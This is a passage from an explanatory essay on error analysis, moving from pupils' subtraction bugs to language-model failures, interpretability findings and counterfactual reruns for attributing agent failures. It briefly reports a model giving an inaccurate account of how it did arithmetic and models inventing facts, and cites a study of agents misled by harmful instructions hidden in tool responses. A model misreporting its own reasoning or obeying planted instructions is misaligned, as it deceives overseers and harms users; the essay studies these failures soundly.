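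Brown and Burton analysed the subtraction work of 1,325 pupils. The most common bug, which 57 pupils had on its own, was changing a zero to nine when borrowing and then failing to borrow from the next column. Another 54 consistently took the smaller digit from the larger. These two groups were only about 8% of the pupils, so a teacher who knew only the most common bugs would recognise few of the bugs in a class. By 1980, after several thousand tests, the catalogue had grown to 89 bugs, and researchers rarely found new ones.

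A bug predicts a pupil's answers very well, but it doesn't explain how the pupil acquired it. Brown and VanLehn describe the catalogue as a deliberately ad hoc theory, since the researchers could define a bug in whatever way fitted the answers. They found it easy to make up plausible stories about where a bug came from, and wrote several for each one before looking for a pattern. For the bug above, one story is that the teacher had taught only the first half of borrowing across zero. VanLehn checked textbooks and found that they always teach it as a whole, so the pupils had probably failed to learn part of it or forgotten it.

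Brown and VanLehn tried to replace these stories with a general theory. They proposed that pupils who are missing part of a procedure will sometimes reach what they called an *impasse*, a step they can't carry out, such as taking one from zero. A computer program would stop there, but a pupil improvises a *repair* and carries on. A good theory would generate all the bugs that pupils have and none of the absurd ones that no pupil would have.

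Their theory generated 22 of the 89 bugs. They could raise this to 43 by adding nine conditions that trigger a repair, such as "the top digit is zero". But they had picked the nine to fit the data and described them as nearly as ad hoc as a list of the bugs, so they left them out of the theory. Few failure taxonomies for language models are this strict. Adding another category is an easy way to cover more failures, but the extra coverage is of little use if the category wouldn't help predict anything about the next test.

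### When the bugs change

If a bug is a repair, the same pupil could make a different repair next time. A pupil who doesn't know how to borrow from zero can get past the zero in 305 − 128 in at least two ways:

| What the pupil does at the zero | Answer |
|---|---|
| Skips it and takes one from the hundreds | 87 |
| Leaves everything as it is, but adds ten to the units anyway | 187 |

In both cases the pupil then borrows normally for the tens column. Brown and VanLehn predicted that a pupil might have one of these bugs on one test and the other a few days later, and they called this switch *bug migration*. They did not expect either bug to turn into the one that gives 277, because a pupil with that bug probably never notices a problem at the zero.

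In 1980 the researchers had only anecdotal evidence for bug migration, in which one bug replaces another over a short period. They had assumed that pupils' bugs would be as stable as bugs in computer programs, and admitted that "we had been blinded by our metaphor". VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* reports that a 1982 study confirmed that some bugs do migrate. Other pupils kept the same bug for months. A few switched repairs in the middle of a test, which the researchers called *tinkering*. Their diagnostic program, DEBUGGY, couldn't diagnose these pupils, and the researchers found them only by going through the answers by hand.

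*Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn's later explanation that the underlying procedure is stable but incomplete, and that only the repairs vary. If so, the usual test of whether an error recurs can be misleading. A pupil who answers 87 on Monday and 187 on Wednesday appears to be making slips, but both answers come from the same missing step, and teaching that step should fix both.

A theory that allows pupils to switch between bugs could easily be stretched to fit any set of answers. Brown and VanLehn guarded against this by requiring that all the bugs a pupil switches between be repairs of the same impasse. An evaluator who suspects that a model's varied wrong answers have one origin similarly needs to specify in advance which wrong answers could be attributed to that origin.

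### Predicting a model's errors from its training

Evaluators can test language models the way BUGGY tested pupils, with questions chosen to distinguish one rule from another. They can also study a model's workings directly, because people built it and have access to them.

One option is to reason from how developers train models. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next piece of text, which is called *autoregression*. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained this way would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where its likelihood should make no difference. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found the predicted effects.

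One of the tasks was to decode a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, *cat* becomes *png*. The same method works for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than at rarer shifts.

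This resembles the strong version of contrastive analysis, which also predicted errors in advance. McCoy and colleagues' predictions were more successful but less specific. They could predict which messages GPT-4 would get wrong more often, whereas BUGGY could predict the wrong answer itself. Their results also don't prove that autoregression causes the errors. People also find likely sentences easier to decode, because they can guess a word from a few letters. To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would have to train similar models with different objectives and compare their errors.

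Those models are now very old. McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests in 2024 on an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. This model did much better than the older ones, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But on the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to reason more on less likely cases.

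Accuracy becomes less useful for this test as models improve. If a current model decodes every message correctly, likely and unlikely messages will both score 100%, even though the tendency behind the earlier errors may remain. An evaluator would then have to use harder messages or compare how much reasoning the model needs for each kind.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They broke its internal activity into *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how features affected one another on a given prompt, then suppressed or strengthened some in the model to check whether the output changed as expected.

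When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the 1 and add the tens.

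The model had presumably learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and had learned to calculate separately, from being trained to produce right answers. An evaluator who took the explanation as evidence of how the model calculated would infer the wrong system. In this case the model answered at once and explained afterwards. When a model writes out its working before answering, the working can be part of the calculation, so it is better evidence, though it may still leave things out.

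The two methods would sometimes produce the same error. A model that answered 85 could have used the school method and forgotten to carry the 1, or its rough estimate could have been too low, making 85 the nearest number ending in 5. Sums that need no carrying would help to distinguish the two causes. For 32 + 54, a forgotten carry can't cause an error, but a poor estimate could give 76 or 96 instead of 86. An analyst who knew only of the school method would have no reason to try such sums.

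Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model came to invent facts. They found features that made it decline by default to answer questions about a person, and other features that responded to familiar names and switched this default off. The model therefore gave the right sport for a famous name such as Michael Jordan, but declined to answer when the name was made up.

The errors occurred when a name was familiar to the model but the relevant fact was not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model also invented answers about a person who didn't exist.

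This explanation is more informative than a label such as "lack of knowledge", because the model also lacked knowledge about the made-up person and correctly said so. If the mechanism is general, invented facts should be more common for moderately well-known people than for celebrities or unknown people. An evaluator could test this on any model by asking about people of varying fame, without examining its internals.

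Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing. The examples they published are therefore among the clearest. Larger models may add numbers in some other way. So an evaluator may be able to get internal evidence about a particular failure, but shouldn't expect a full description of the system that produced it.

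### Training models as language learners

Researchers can also choose what a model learns and see which errors follow. Some have done this to study second-language learning, by training models on one language and then another.

*BLiSS 1.0* (Gao, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respond differently to learners' actual errors and artificial ones. The researchers built the benchmark from 2.8 million pairs of learners' sentences and corrections. Each of its 136,867 items has three versions of a sentence. In one example, the corrected version is "There are a lot of benefits when we play sports". The learner wrote "when we play the sports", and a program produced "when the we play sports", which has the same kind of error in a different place. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each version. They expected a model that had learned something like a learner's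 system to assign the highest probability to the correction and the lowest to the artificial sentence.

| Model | Trained on | Prefers learner's error to artificial one | Ranks all three as expected | Prefers learner's error to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | Ordinary French and English text | 67.5% | 57.6% | 12.8% |
| SLABERT-FR | French speech to children, then English | 52.2% | 16.2% | 57.5% |
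| LM-EF | Essays by learners of English | 51.9% | 15.2% | 39.5% |
| Chance | | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |

The model trained on learners' own essays hardly did better than chance, and the best results came from models trained mostly on ordinary text. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tested the learner-trained models on only one part of the benchmark. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on learners' language made models too likely to accept errors of any kind. But the benchmark may also be measuring how well a model predicts ordinary English. "When the we play sports" is very odd, and any good model of English should assign it a lower probability than "when we play the sports", even if it has no information about learners.

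Gao and colleagues also found that most models were better at telling learners' errors from artificial ones when the learner spoke the model's other language. CroissantLLM's score rose from 67.5% overall to 81.8% for French speakers. They take this as strong evidence that the models have learned patterns of transfer. To rule out that French speakers' errors are simply easier to tell from artificial ones, they would need to show that a model trained on French does better on those sentences than a similar model trained on Japanese. The benchmark also has Bley-Vroman's problem, because its items begin with a correction and a label such as "unnecessary determiner" and don't include the rules that led learners to make the errors.

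In *Dango*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) controlled the training much more closely. They wanted a model that had learned Japanese and almost no English, which was difficult because Japanese web pages contain a lot of English. A model trained on the unfiltered pages scored 92% on a test of English grammar where guessing gives 50%. The researchers removed the pages with the most English, about 30% of the total, and any remaining line with more than four English words in a row. The model they trained on the rest, Dango, scored about 65%. They then taught it English with roughly 9,000 short lessons, written by GPT-5.2, that explained English words in Japanese.

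A judge model examined seven features of Dango's English, including tense, agreement and the pairing of verbs with nouns. The researchers compared the results with essays by Japanese learners. In the table, lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Model | How often it used each feature | How errors were spread across features | How high the error rates were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dango | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.247 |
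| Same design, unfiltered Japanese pages | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.250 |
| llm-jp-3, trained on several languages | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.5, told to write like a Japanese learner | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.193 |

Dango and the unfiltered model differ only in the Japanese text they learned from, so the filtering probably made Dango's errors more like a learner's. No linguist could run this experiment on people. The effect is clear for the spread of errors but almost absent for the error rates. Some of the difference could be chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

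It is less clear that the errors come from Japanese. In the spread of its errors, Dango was slightly closer to Korean learners than to Japanese ones, which Matta and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the two languages. But its error rates were also closer to those of Thai learners (0.127) than Japanese learners (0.247), and Thai is the least similar to Japanese of the languages they compared. Differences in how well each group knew English may explain this. The seven features don't include articles, although the paper's example of transfer from Japanese is a missing article, in "I went to library". The models were also translating sentences, while the learners were writing essays.

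A better test would be to give the same English lessons to a second model that had first learned French. If the errors come from the first language, that model should leave out fewer articles than Dango, because French has articles and Japanese doesn't.

GPT-5.5 produced a similar profile without any of this training. It is very proficient in English and was imitating a learner because the researchers asked it to. Dango made errors because its English was poor. The two models therefore have very different systems, but an analyst who compared only their error counts could easily conclude that they were the same kind of learner.

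### Does a model have an interlanguage?

Corder's method assumes that a learner is doing their best with a fairly stable set of rules. In some ways, researchers can look for such rules more easily in a model than in a person. They can train two models that differ in one respect, examine the features active during a single answer, and ask a model thousands of questions without fatigue or learning affecting its answers. A finished model also stays the same until its developer changes it, whereas a learner's rules may have changed by the next lesson.

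The rules a model appears to follow can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.5 writes nearly perfect English by default and a learner's English on request, so neither set of sentences alone shows everything it has learned. Less obvious changes can matter too. A model may add two numbers by one method when it answers immediately and by another when it writes out the steps. Evaluators who infer a rule from one kind of prompt may be describing only how the model responds to that kind of prompt.

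There may also be no short set of rules behind a model's errors. A pupil's subtraction procedure fits on a page because a teacher taught it as a series of steps. Nobody taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine an estimate with a last digit, and it could have many such methods for different sizes of number. An evaluator can still summarise its behaviour with a simple rule, but the rule may fail on cases that look similar to those already tested.

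Instability alone doesn't rule out the comparison, because people's errors vary too. Selinker's learners went back to old errors when they were anxious, and VanLehn's pupils moved between bugs. VanLehn looked for something more stable underneath, and the same approach may work for some model failures. Kalai and colleagues' model gave three different wrong dates for one person's birthday. The stable part may be that the model lacks the correct date and answers anyway. This somewhat resembles an impasse followed by a repair, although a pupil has only a few repairs to choose from and a model can output any date.

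An evaluator can therefore infer a rule for a model, as long as they report the conditions in which it holds. For the model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9, the evaluator would try other pairs of decimals, reword and translate the question, and compare answers with and without written reasoning. If the error disappears when the numbers are prices, the model can compare decimals, and the evaluator needs to find out what in the other questions leads it to use a different rule.

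## Rerunning a failed agent run to test a proposed cause

An agent can fail a task after fifty steps, none of which looks like the cause. *Failure attribution* means identifying the step or component that made the run fail. To test a suspected step, an evaluator can often change it, rerun the agent from that point and see whether the run now succeeds. Few evaluators do this, and most published attributions still come from reading the transcript.

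### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined what an attribution should find. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. A run may contain several such mistakes, and the earliest is the *decisive step*. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is the smallest *t* for which

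*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

The result of the rerun depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the later steps change too, "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the earliest mistake decisive in every run, however small, because nothing goes wrong after the correction. If the same fallible agent carries on instead, correcting the earliest mistake may not help, because the agent can still make the next one.

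Zhang and colleagues labeled the failed runs in their benchmark, Who&When, without rerunning them. The benchmark has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts looked for the most severe mistake, which was not necessarily the earliest.

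In 2025, the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of the runs, but the step that caused it in only 14.2%. GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on the shorter transcripts when it read each one all at once (13% versus 19%).

### Finding the step by reading

By October 2026, models were much better at this but still unreliable. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on Who&When and trained *probes* on the seven smallest. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally while reading a step and predicts whether the experts chose that step.

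| Model and method | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best of three prompts | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 48% | 29% |

No model scored higher than 52% on the short transcripts or 39% on the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so the gap between 39% and 36% on the long ones is a single transcript. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra.

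The probes beat the stated answers of all seven small models on both sets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. That may be right, but the probes were trained on labelled transcripts from the same benchmark, while the models answered without that training. A probe could have learned which positions in a run, or which agents, the experts tended to blame. A classifier given only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the probes' score comes from these patterns.

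*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then use the map to choose the decisive step. This method found the labelled step in 52.7% of Who&When runs, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 steps or more. It found the right step in 80.3% of 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose designers planted an error in each run. Planted errors have the big advantage that their location is certain, but they may also be easier to spot than errors the agent made itself.

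Except for the planted errors, these scores measure agreement with experts who, like the models, had only read the transcripts. A model gets no credit for naming a different step, even if changing that step would have made the run succeed.

### Changing one step and continuing the run

A *counterfactual rerun* tests the attribution directly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around such reruns, with agents that do office work for a simulated online shop. One model reads a failed run and proposes a different action at one step. The test then has five stages:

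1. Restore the shop to its state just before that step, by repeating the agent's recorded actions and checking that every response matches the original.
2. Carry out the proposed action instead of the agent's own.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and check the result. Do this five times, because the agent's choices are partly random.
4. Restore the same state, repeat the agent's *original* action, and let it continue five times from there.
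5. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the proposed one.

The runs with the original action are a control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The control proved essential, because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted their 62 failures at random steps and changed nothing. They had kept only failures that rarely recovered when restarted at the agent's first irreversible action (3.5% of the time on average), so the chance of recovering without a repair evidently depends on where the restart happens. The control therefore has to start at the same step as the repair.

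In one of the failed runs, the agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed a repair, including these:

| Proposed by | Step | New action | Successes with new action | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
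| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Steps 34 and 43 may both be good places to intervene, while a change at step 42, right before the email, seems to have made things worse. But five reruns are very few. Even if looking up the order at step 34 made no difference, all three successes would occur in the repaired runs by chance one time in 12.

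Across all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as the others. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repairs, so a model's agreement with the others about where a run went wrong is a poor measure of its ability to fix the run.

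### When more than one step qualifies

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to score every step of a failed run except the last. A model proposes replacements for each step, normally three. A step's *causal responsibility score* is 1 if at least one of its replacements turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for €1,450, after checking the amount against the purchase order.

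| Step | What the agent did | Best replacement | Result of the rerun | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the invoice | Open it in another program | Pays €1,540 | 0 |
| 2 | Noted the amount as €1,540 | Note €1,450 | Pays €1,450 | 1 |
| 3 | Looked up the supplier's bank account | Look it up in another record | Pays €1,540 | 0 |
| 4 | Marked the amount as checked without opening the order | Open the order | Notices the difference and pays €1,450 | 1 |
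| 5 | Paid €1,540 | Not tested | | |

Steps 2 and 4 both score 1. The agent wrote down the wrong amount and then failed to check it, and correcting either mistake would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects step 2 because it comes first. Replacing step 5 with a payment of €1,450 would also have saved the run, but CausalFlow doesn't score the final step.

The phrase "root cause" implies that one cause lies beneath the others, and these reruns don't reveal one. Step 2 is the decisive step only because of a tie-breaking rule. A developer might reasonably care more about step 4, since a working check would catch other wrong amounts too. A more accurate description is that the failure required both mistakes and that correcting either one prevented it. This situation is common. Bonagiri and colleagues report that in many of their failed runs, between one and three steps qualified.

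The score also depends on how many replacements the evaluator tries. If each replacement for a step has a 20% chance of rescuing the run, the step has a 20% chance of scoring 1 with one attempt, 49% with three and 89% with ten (1 − 0.8ᴷ for K attempts). A score of 0 may only mean that the model proposed no replacement that worked. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that weak proposals can miss a responsible step. In their tests, the number of repaired runs rose with up to three replacements, but the gains beyond that were small for the extra computation.

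CausalFlow has no control like Canale and Soulis's, so it can misidentify the cause of a failure when an agent behaves partly at random. If 27.7% of continuations succeed when nothing has changed, three replacements that have no effect still have a 62% chance of producing at least one success, which would make the replaced step look like the cause of the failure.

Most of CausalFlow's results don't come from real reruns, either. The researchers executed the changed runs only for a programming benchmark. For school mathematics, web questions and medical browsing, a language model predicted from reading whether the changed run would have succeeded. Those three supplied 354 of the 555 repairs.

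The model that proposed replacements had also seen the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When it wasn't shown the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the web questions. The share fell by six points on medical browsing, barely changed on mathematics and rose by six points on programming. Some of the web repairs may have worked because the replacement revealed the answer to the agent.

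The paper reports that 68% to 84% of the steps with a score of 1, depending on the benchmark, had a replacement that rescued the run, but by its own definitions this should be 100%. Perhaps some of the rescues didn't happen again when the researchers checked, as one would expect if they were due to chance.

### Sharing responsibility between steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the state before a step and lets the same agent choose again many times, rather than supplying a better action. If the run then succeeds much more often, the choice at that step mattered.

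This creates a problem for early steps, because restarting the invoice run at step 1 also gives the agent a second chance at step 2. An agent that misreads one invoice in ten will usually copy the amount correctly the second time, so step 1 will seem important even though nothing was wrong with it. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. In the invoice run that would probably be step 4, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule gives step 2.

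Shah's other option is to divide the responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing a result among those who produced it. Shah tested it on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The expected total effect was 0.91, which means that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| Bad steps kept from the failed run | Chance of failure |
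|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Keeping one bad step while the other is free to change raises the chance of failure by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Keeping that step when the other bad step is also kept raises the chance by 0.70. The Shapley value is the average of these two increases, which is 0.455 for each step. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps and close to zero for the irrelevant third step.

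Equal shares describe the invoice failure better than a single decisive step does. But calculating them requires testing every combination of kept and changed steps. A five-step run has 32 combinations, and a run of 66 steps, the average length in Canale and Soulis's study, has more than 10¹⁹. Shah therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of combinations, and the estimate is less precise when the sample is small. Shah validated the method only on artificial processes with known answers and demonstrated it with simulated tools, so its accuracy on real agents' failures is unknown.

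### A different agent may need a different repair

The results of all these methods depend on which model finishes the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied failures by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a simulated environment. They chose repairs by rerunning either the 7B model or the larger Qwen2.5-14B, then measured how well each choice worked for the 7B model. The 7B model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower when repairs were chosen using the larger model.

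In one run, the best repair for both models was going to the fridge, but at step 0 for the smaller model and at step 20 for the larger. The larger model would have succeeded from step 0 without help, so a repair there would not have improved its result. The decisive step therefore depends on which agent continues the run. An expert who imagines how the run would have gone is likely to imagine a more capable agent than the real one, and may misidentify the decisive step.

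Liao and Liang also tried accepting a repair after one successful rerun, as CausalFlow does, or after two successes in three reruns. These rules can't distinguish a repair that works occasionally from one that nearly always works. Repairs chosen this way had success rates 23 to 58 percentage points lower than those chosen by comparing success rates.

### Checking that the restored run matches the original

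A rerun is useful only if it starts from the state the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states from a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so the agent couldn't cause any differences.

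| What the researchers restored | Runs that diverged, 5% tool failures | Runs that diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| The saved state | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The saved state and the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer usually takes its "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence. The saved state didn't include the run's position in that sequence, so after a restart, tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Five copies of each restored state always agreed with one another, so a researcher who checked only that the reruns were consistent would have missed the problem.

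The final grade never changed, because the program kept retrying until its tools worked. Nobody has measured whether such differences would change the decisions of a language model, which might give up or try something else when a tool fails.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar problems in 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. When they executed each agent's recorded code again with the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the original. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Of the 29 mismatches under the recorded settings, 25 were trivial and came from text about when a login expired. In the other four, the verdict and everything the agent saw were the same, but the phone's stored data was different, including its password-reset codes. That difference would matter only if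 a later step used the data, as a repair might.

Exact reruns may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, with the same random seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. All 34 replies matched when they ran the test on a server they controlled. With hosted models, evaluators will usually have to compare success rates over many reruns.

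### A reporting standard for claims about causes

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue mainly that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They point out that, according to the study behind the MAST taxonomy, verification failures are also frequent in successful runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from their own work, using a collection of agent runs on tasks whose designers had hidden harmful instructions in material the agent would read. In 85% of the runs where the agent did something unsafe, the instructions were in a response from an online service. This isn't evidence that agents are especially easy to mislead through such responses, because the designers had put the instructions there in 85% of the tasks that could be classified. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds of an unsafe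 action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files and similar material. The 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't establish a difference in either direction.

They propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should restore a state from the run, change only that thing, and let the same agent continue. They would accept a cheaper method, such as a judge model, once someone had checked it against a representative set of failures tested this way. Researchers should also report how closely a restored run matches the original when they change nothing. Without this evidence, they should present the attribution as unverified.

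An evaluator can change the history by correcting an error in it, attributing the same words to a different agent, inserting a new error, or substituting harmless text of the same length. The harmless text is a useful control because a long history alone may make an agent do worse late in a run.

Few researchers do anything like this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The models worked from summaries, so they may have missed some. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't applied the standard themselves yet either, as they have published an experiment design but not run the experiment.

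### What reruns cost

Meeting the standard could require thousands of runs. Their design uses 288 restored states, eight versions of the history and three runs of each, or 6,912 continuations in all. Even then, it could reliably detect only differences of about eight to ten percentage points or more.

Diagnosing one failure thoroughly also takes a lot of work. For a 66-step run, three replacements per step with five continuations each, plus five controls per step, would take 1,320 continuations. CausalFlow was much cheaper, at 5 to 51 cents per repaired failure depending on the benchmark (its costs, including the original runs, divided by its repairs). But its tasks were fairly short, and for most of them a model only predicted the outcome.

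*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to save money by rerunning a single decision. The evaluator edits the information the model has at one point and compares only what the model does next. This also avoids a problem with full reruns, which can diverge later for reasons unrelated to the edit. However, a better next decision doesn't guarantee that the run would have succeeded.

An evaluator could read the transcript to choose two or three suspect steps and rerun the agent only from those. Testing three steps, with one replacement each and ten continuations from both the original and the replacement, would take 60 continuations. Testing a step that nobody suspects would also be useful, because if changing it rescues the run just as often, reading the transcript did little to help choose the steps.

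Some runs can't be repeated, such as those in which an agent emailed real customers or moved real money. An evaluator can then test a proposed cause only in a simulation, which may differ from the original situation in ways that affect the result.

### Repairs that leave the cause in place

A successful rerun shows that a change was enough to fix one run, but the change may not have removed the cause of the failure. If an evaluator replaces step 5 of the invoice run with the correct payment, the run succeeds even though the agent still misread the invoice and skipped the check.

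Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work without changing the earliest cause. When the models in their study chose to change the final step of a run, 90% of the continuations succeeded. Such a repair may do the last part of the agent's job for it. Canale and Soulis limit this help by allowing only one new action and deleting free-text explanations from it, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent instructions.

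The evaluator can also add the suspected cause to runs that succeeded. Suppose the evaluator changes the noted amount from €1,450 to €1,540 in 20 successful runs, and the agent's check catches the error in 18 of them. Then the wrong amount rarely causes a failure by itself, and the missing check deserves more attention. The evaluator has to make the change before the payment goes out. Otherwise the agent's notes will contradict the bank's records, and the evaluator would learn little about the original failure from how the agent reacts.

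Neither kind of rerun shows how often the agent will fail in the same way on other tasks. To measure that, the evaluator has to test the agent on new invoices. If it copies the next fifty amounts correctly, the wrong figure was probably a mistake in Corder's sense, and the skipped check is the better thing to fix.

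## Using the classification to choose a repair or judge an incident

The last step in error analysis, evaluation, is deciding how much each error matters and what to do about it. A table of categories is of limited help here, because the most common error may be nearly harmless, and knowing its category may not lead to a repair that works.

### Error gravity

Language teachers call the seriousness of an error its *gravity*. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the errors in a list of learners' sentences, often by how much each error interferes with understanding.

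Suppose a customer who means to pay on completion writes to a builder, "I will pay to you until the work finish." A teacher who corrects only *to* and *finish* gets "I will pay you until the work finishes", which is good English but promises payments that stop when the work ends. Correcting only *until* helps the reader more than those two corrections together, because it gives "I will pay to you when the work finish", which any builder would understand.

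The ratings also depend on who gives them. In 1982, Arthur Hughes and Chryssoula Lascaratou asked Greek teachers of English, native English-speaking teachers and native speakers who weren't teachers to rate errors by Greek pupils. The Greek teachers were the strictest and paid most attention to broken rules, while the non-teachers judged mainly by whether they could understand the sentence. Both standards are reasonable, since an examiner tests whether a pupil knows the rules and a customer needs to understand what is written.

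Frequency is therefore a poor guide to what a teacher should treat first. Leaving out *the* was the most common error in McDowell's manuscripts by Japanese scientists, but readers can usually follow a sentence without it. Teaching the difference between *until* and *when* might do more good, even if learners confuse them far less often. Still, a reader who meets a small error in every line may lose patience.

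The same applies to an agent that pays invoices. Suppose that in 1,000 runs it writes the date in the wrong format 60 times and pays the wrong supplier twice. Each date error takes a clerk a minute to correct, and each wrong payment costs €3,000. The date errors are 30 times as common, but they take only an hour of work in total, while the wrong payments cost €6,000. Even a repair that prevented half of the wrong payments would be worth more than one that fixed every date.

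### Two changes to ChatDev

Once a developer knows which failures matter most, their categories should suggest how to fix them. Cemri and colleagues tried this with MAST, their taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, by making two changes to ChatDev, the simulated software company.

In some ChatDev runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement, which MAST labels as disobeying a role. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4%. They had also noticed that its reviewers often checked little more than whether the code compiled, and had approved a chess program that didn't work properly. Adding a step that checked each program against the task's overall aim raised the success rate by 15.6%. Both changes were tested with the same underlying model, GPT-4o.

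Three extra successes in 32 tasks would be a gain of 9.4%, and five would be a gain of 15.6%. If the test was about that size, either gain could be due to chance.

Even a gain that was certainly real wouldn't show that the labelled failure had been the cause. Disobeying a role makes up only 1.5% of MAST's labels across all the systems studied. It may be more common in ChatDev, but 9.4% is a surprisingly large gain if the change only prevented that failure. Giving the chief executive the last word may also have made the discussions longer, giving the agents more chances to notice other problems. A final check is even less specific, because it can catch errors from any source.

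An evaluator could test this by seeing whether the newly successful runs were the ones that had carried the label. Another useful control would be an extra step of the same length without any checking. Cemri and colleagues compared the failure modes before and after their changes, which helps, but a category can also shrink because more runs succeed.

Another of their comparisons suggests that a category's name doesn't reliably show which repair will work. MetaGPT, another simulated software company, had 39% fewer "system design issues" on programming tasks with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system's design stayed the same, so changing the model was enough to prevent many failures in MAST's design category.

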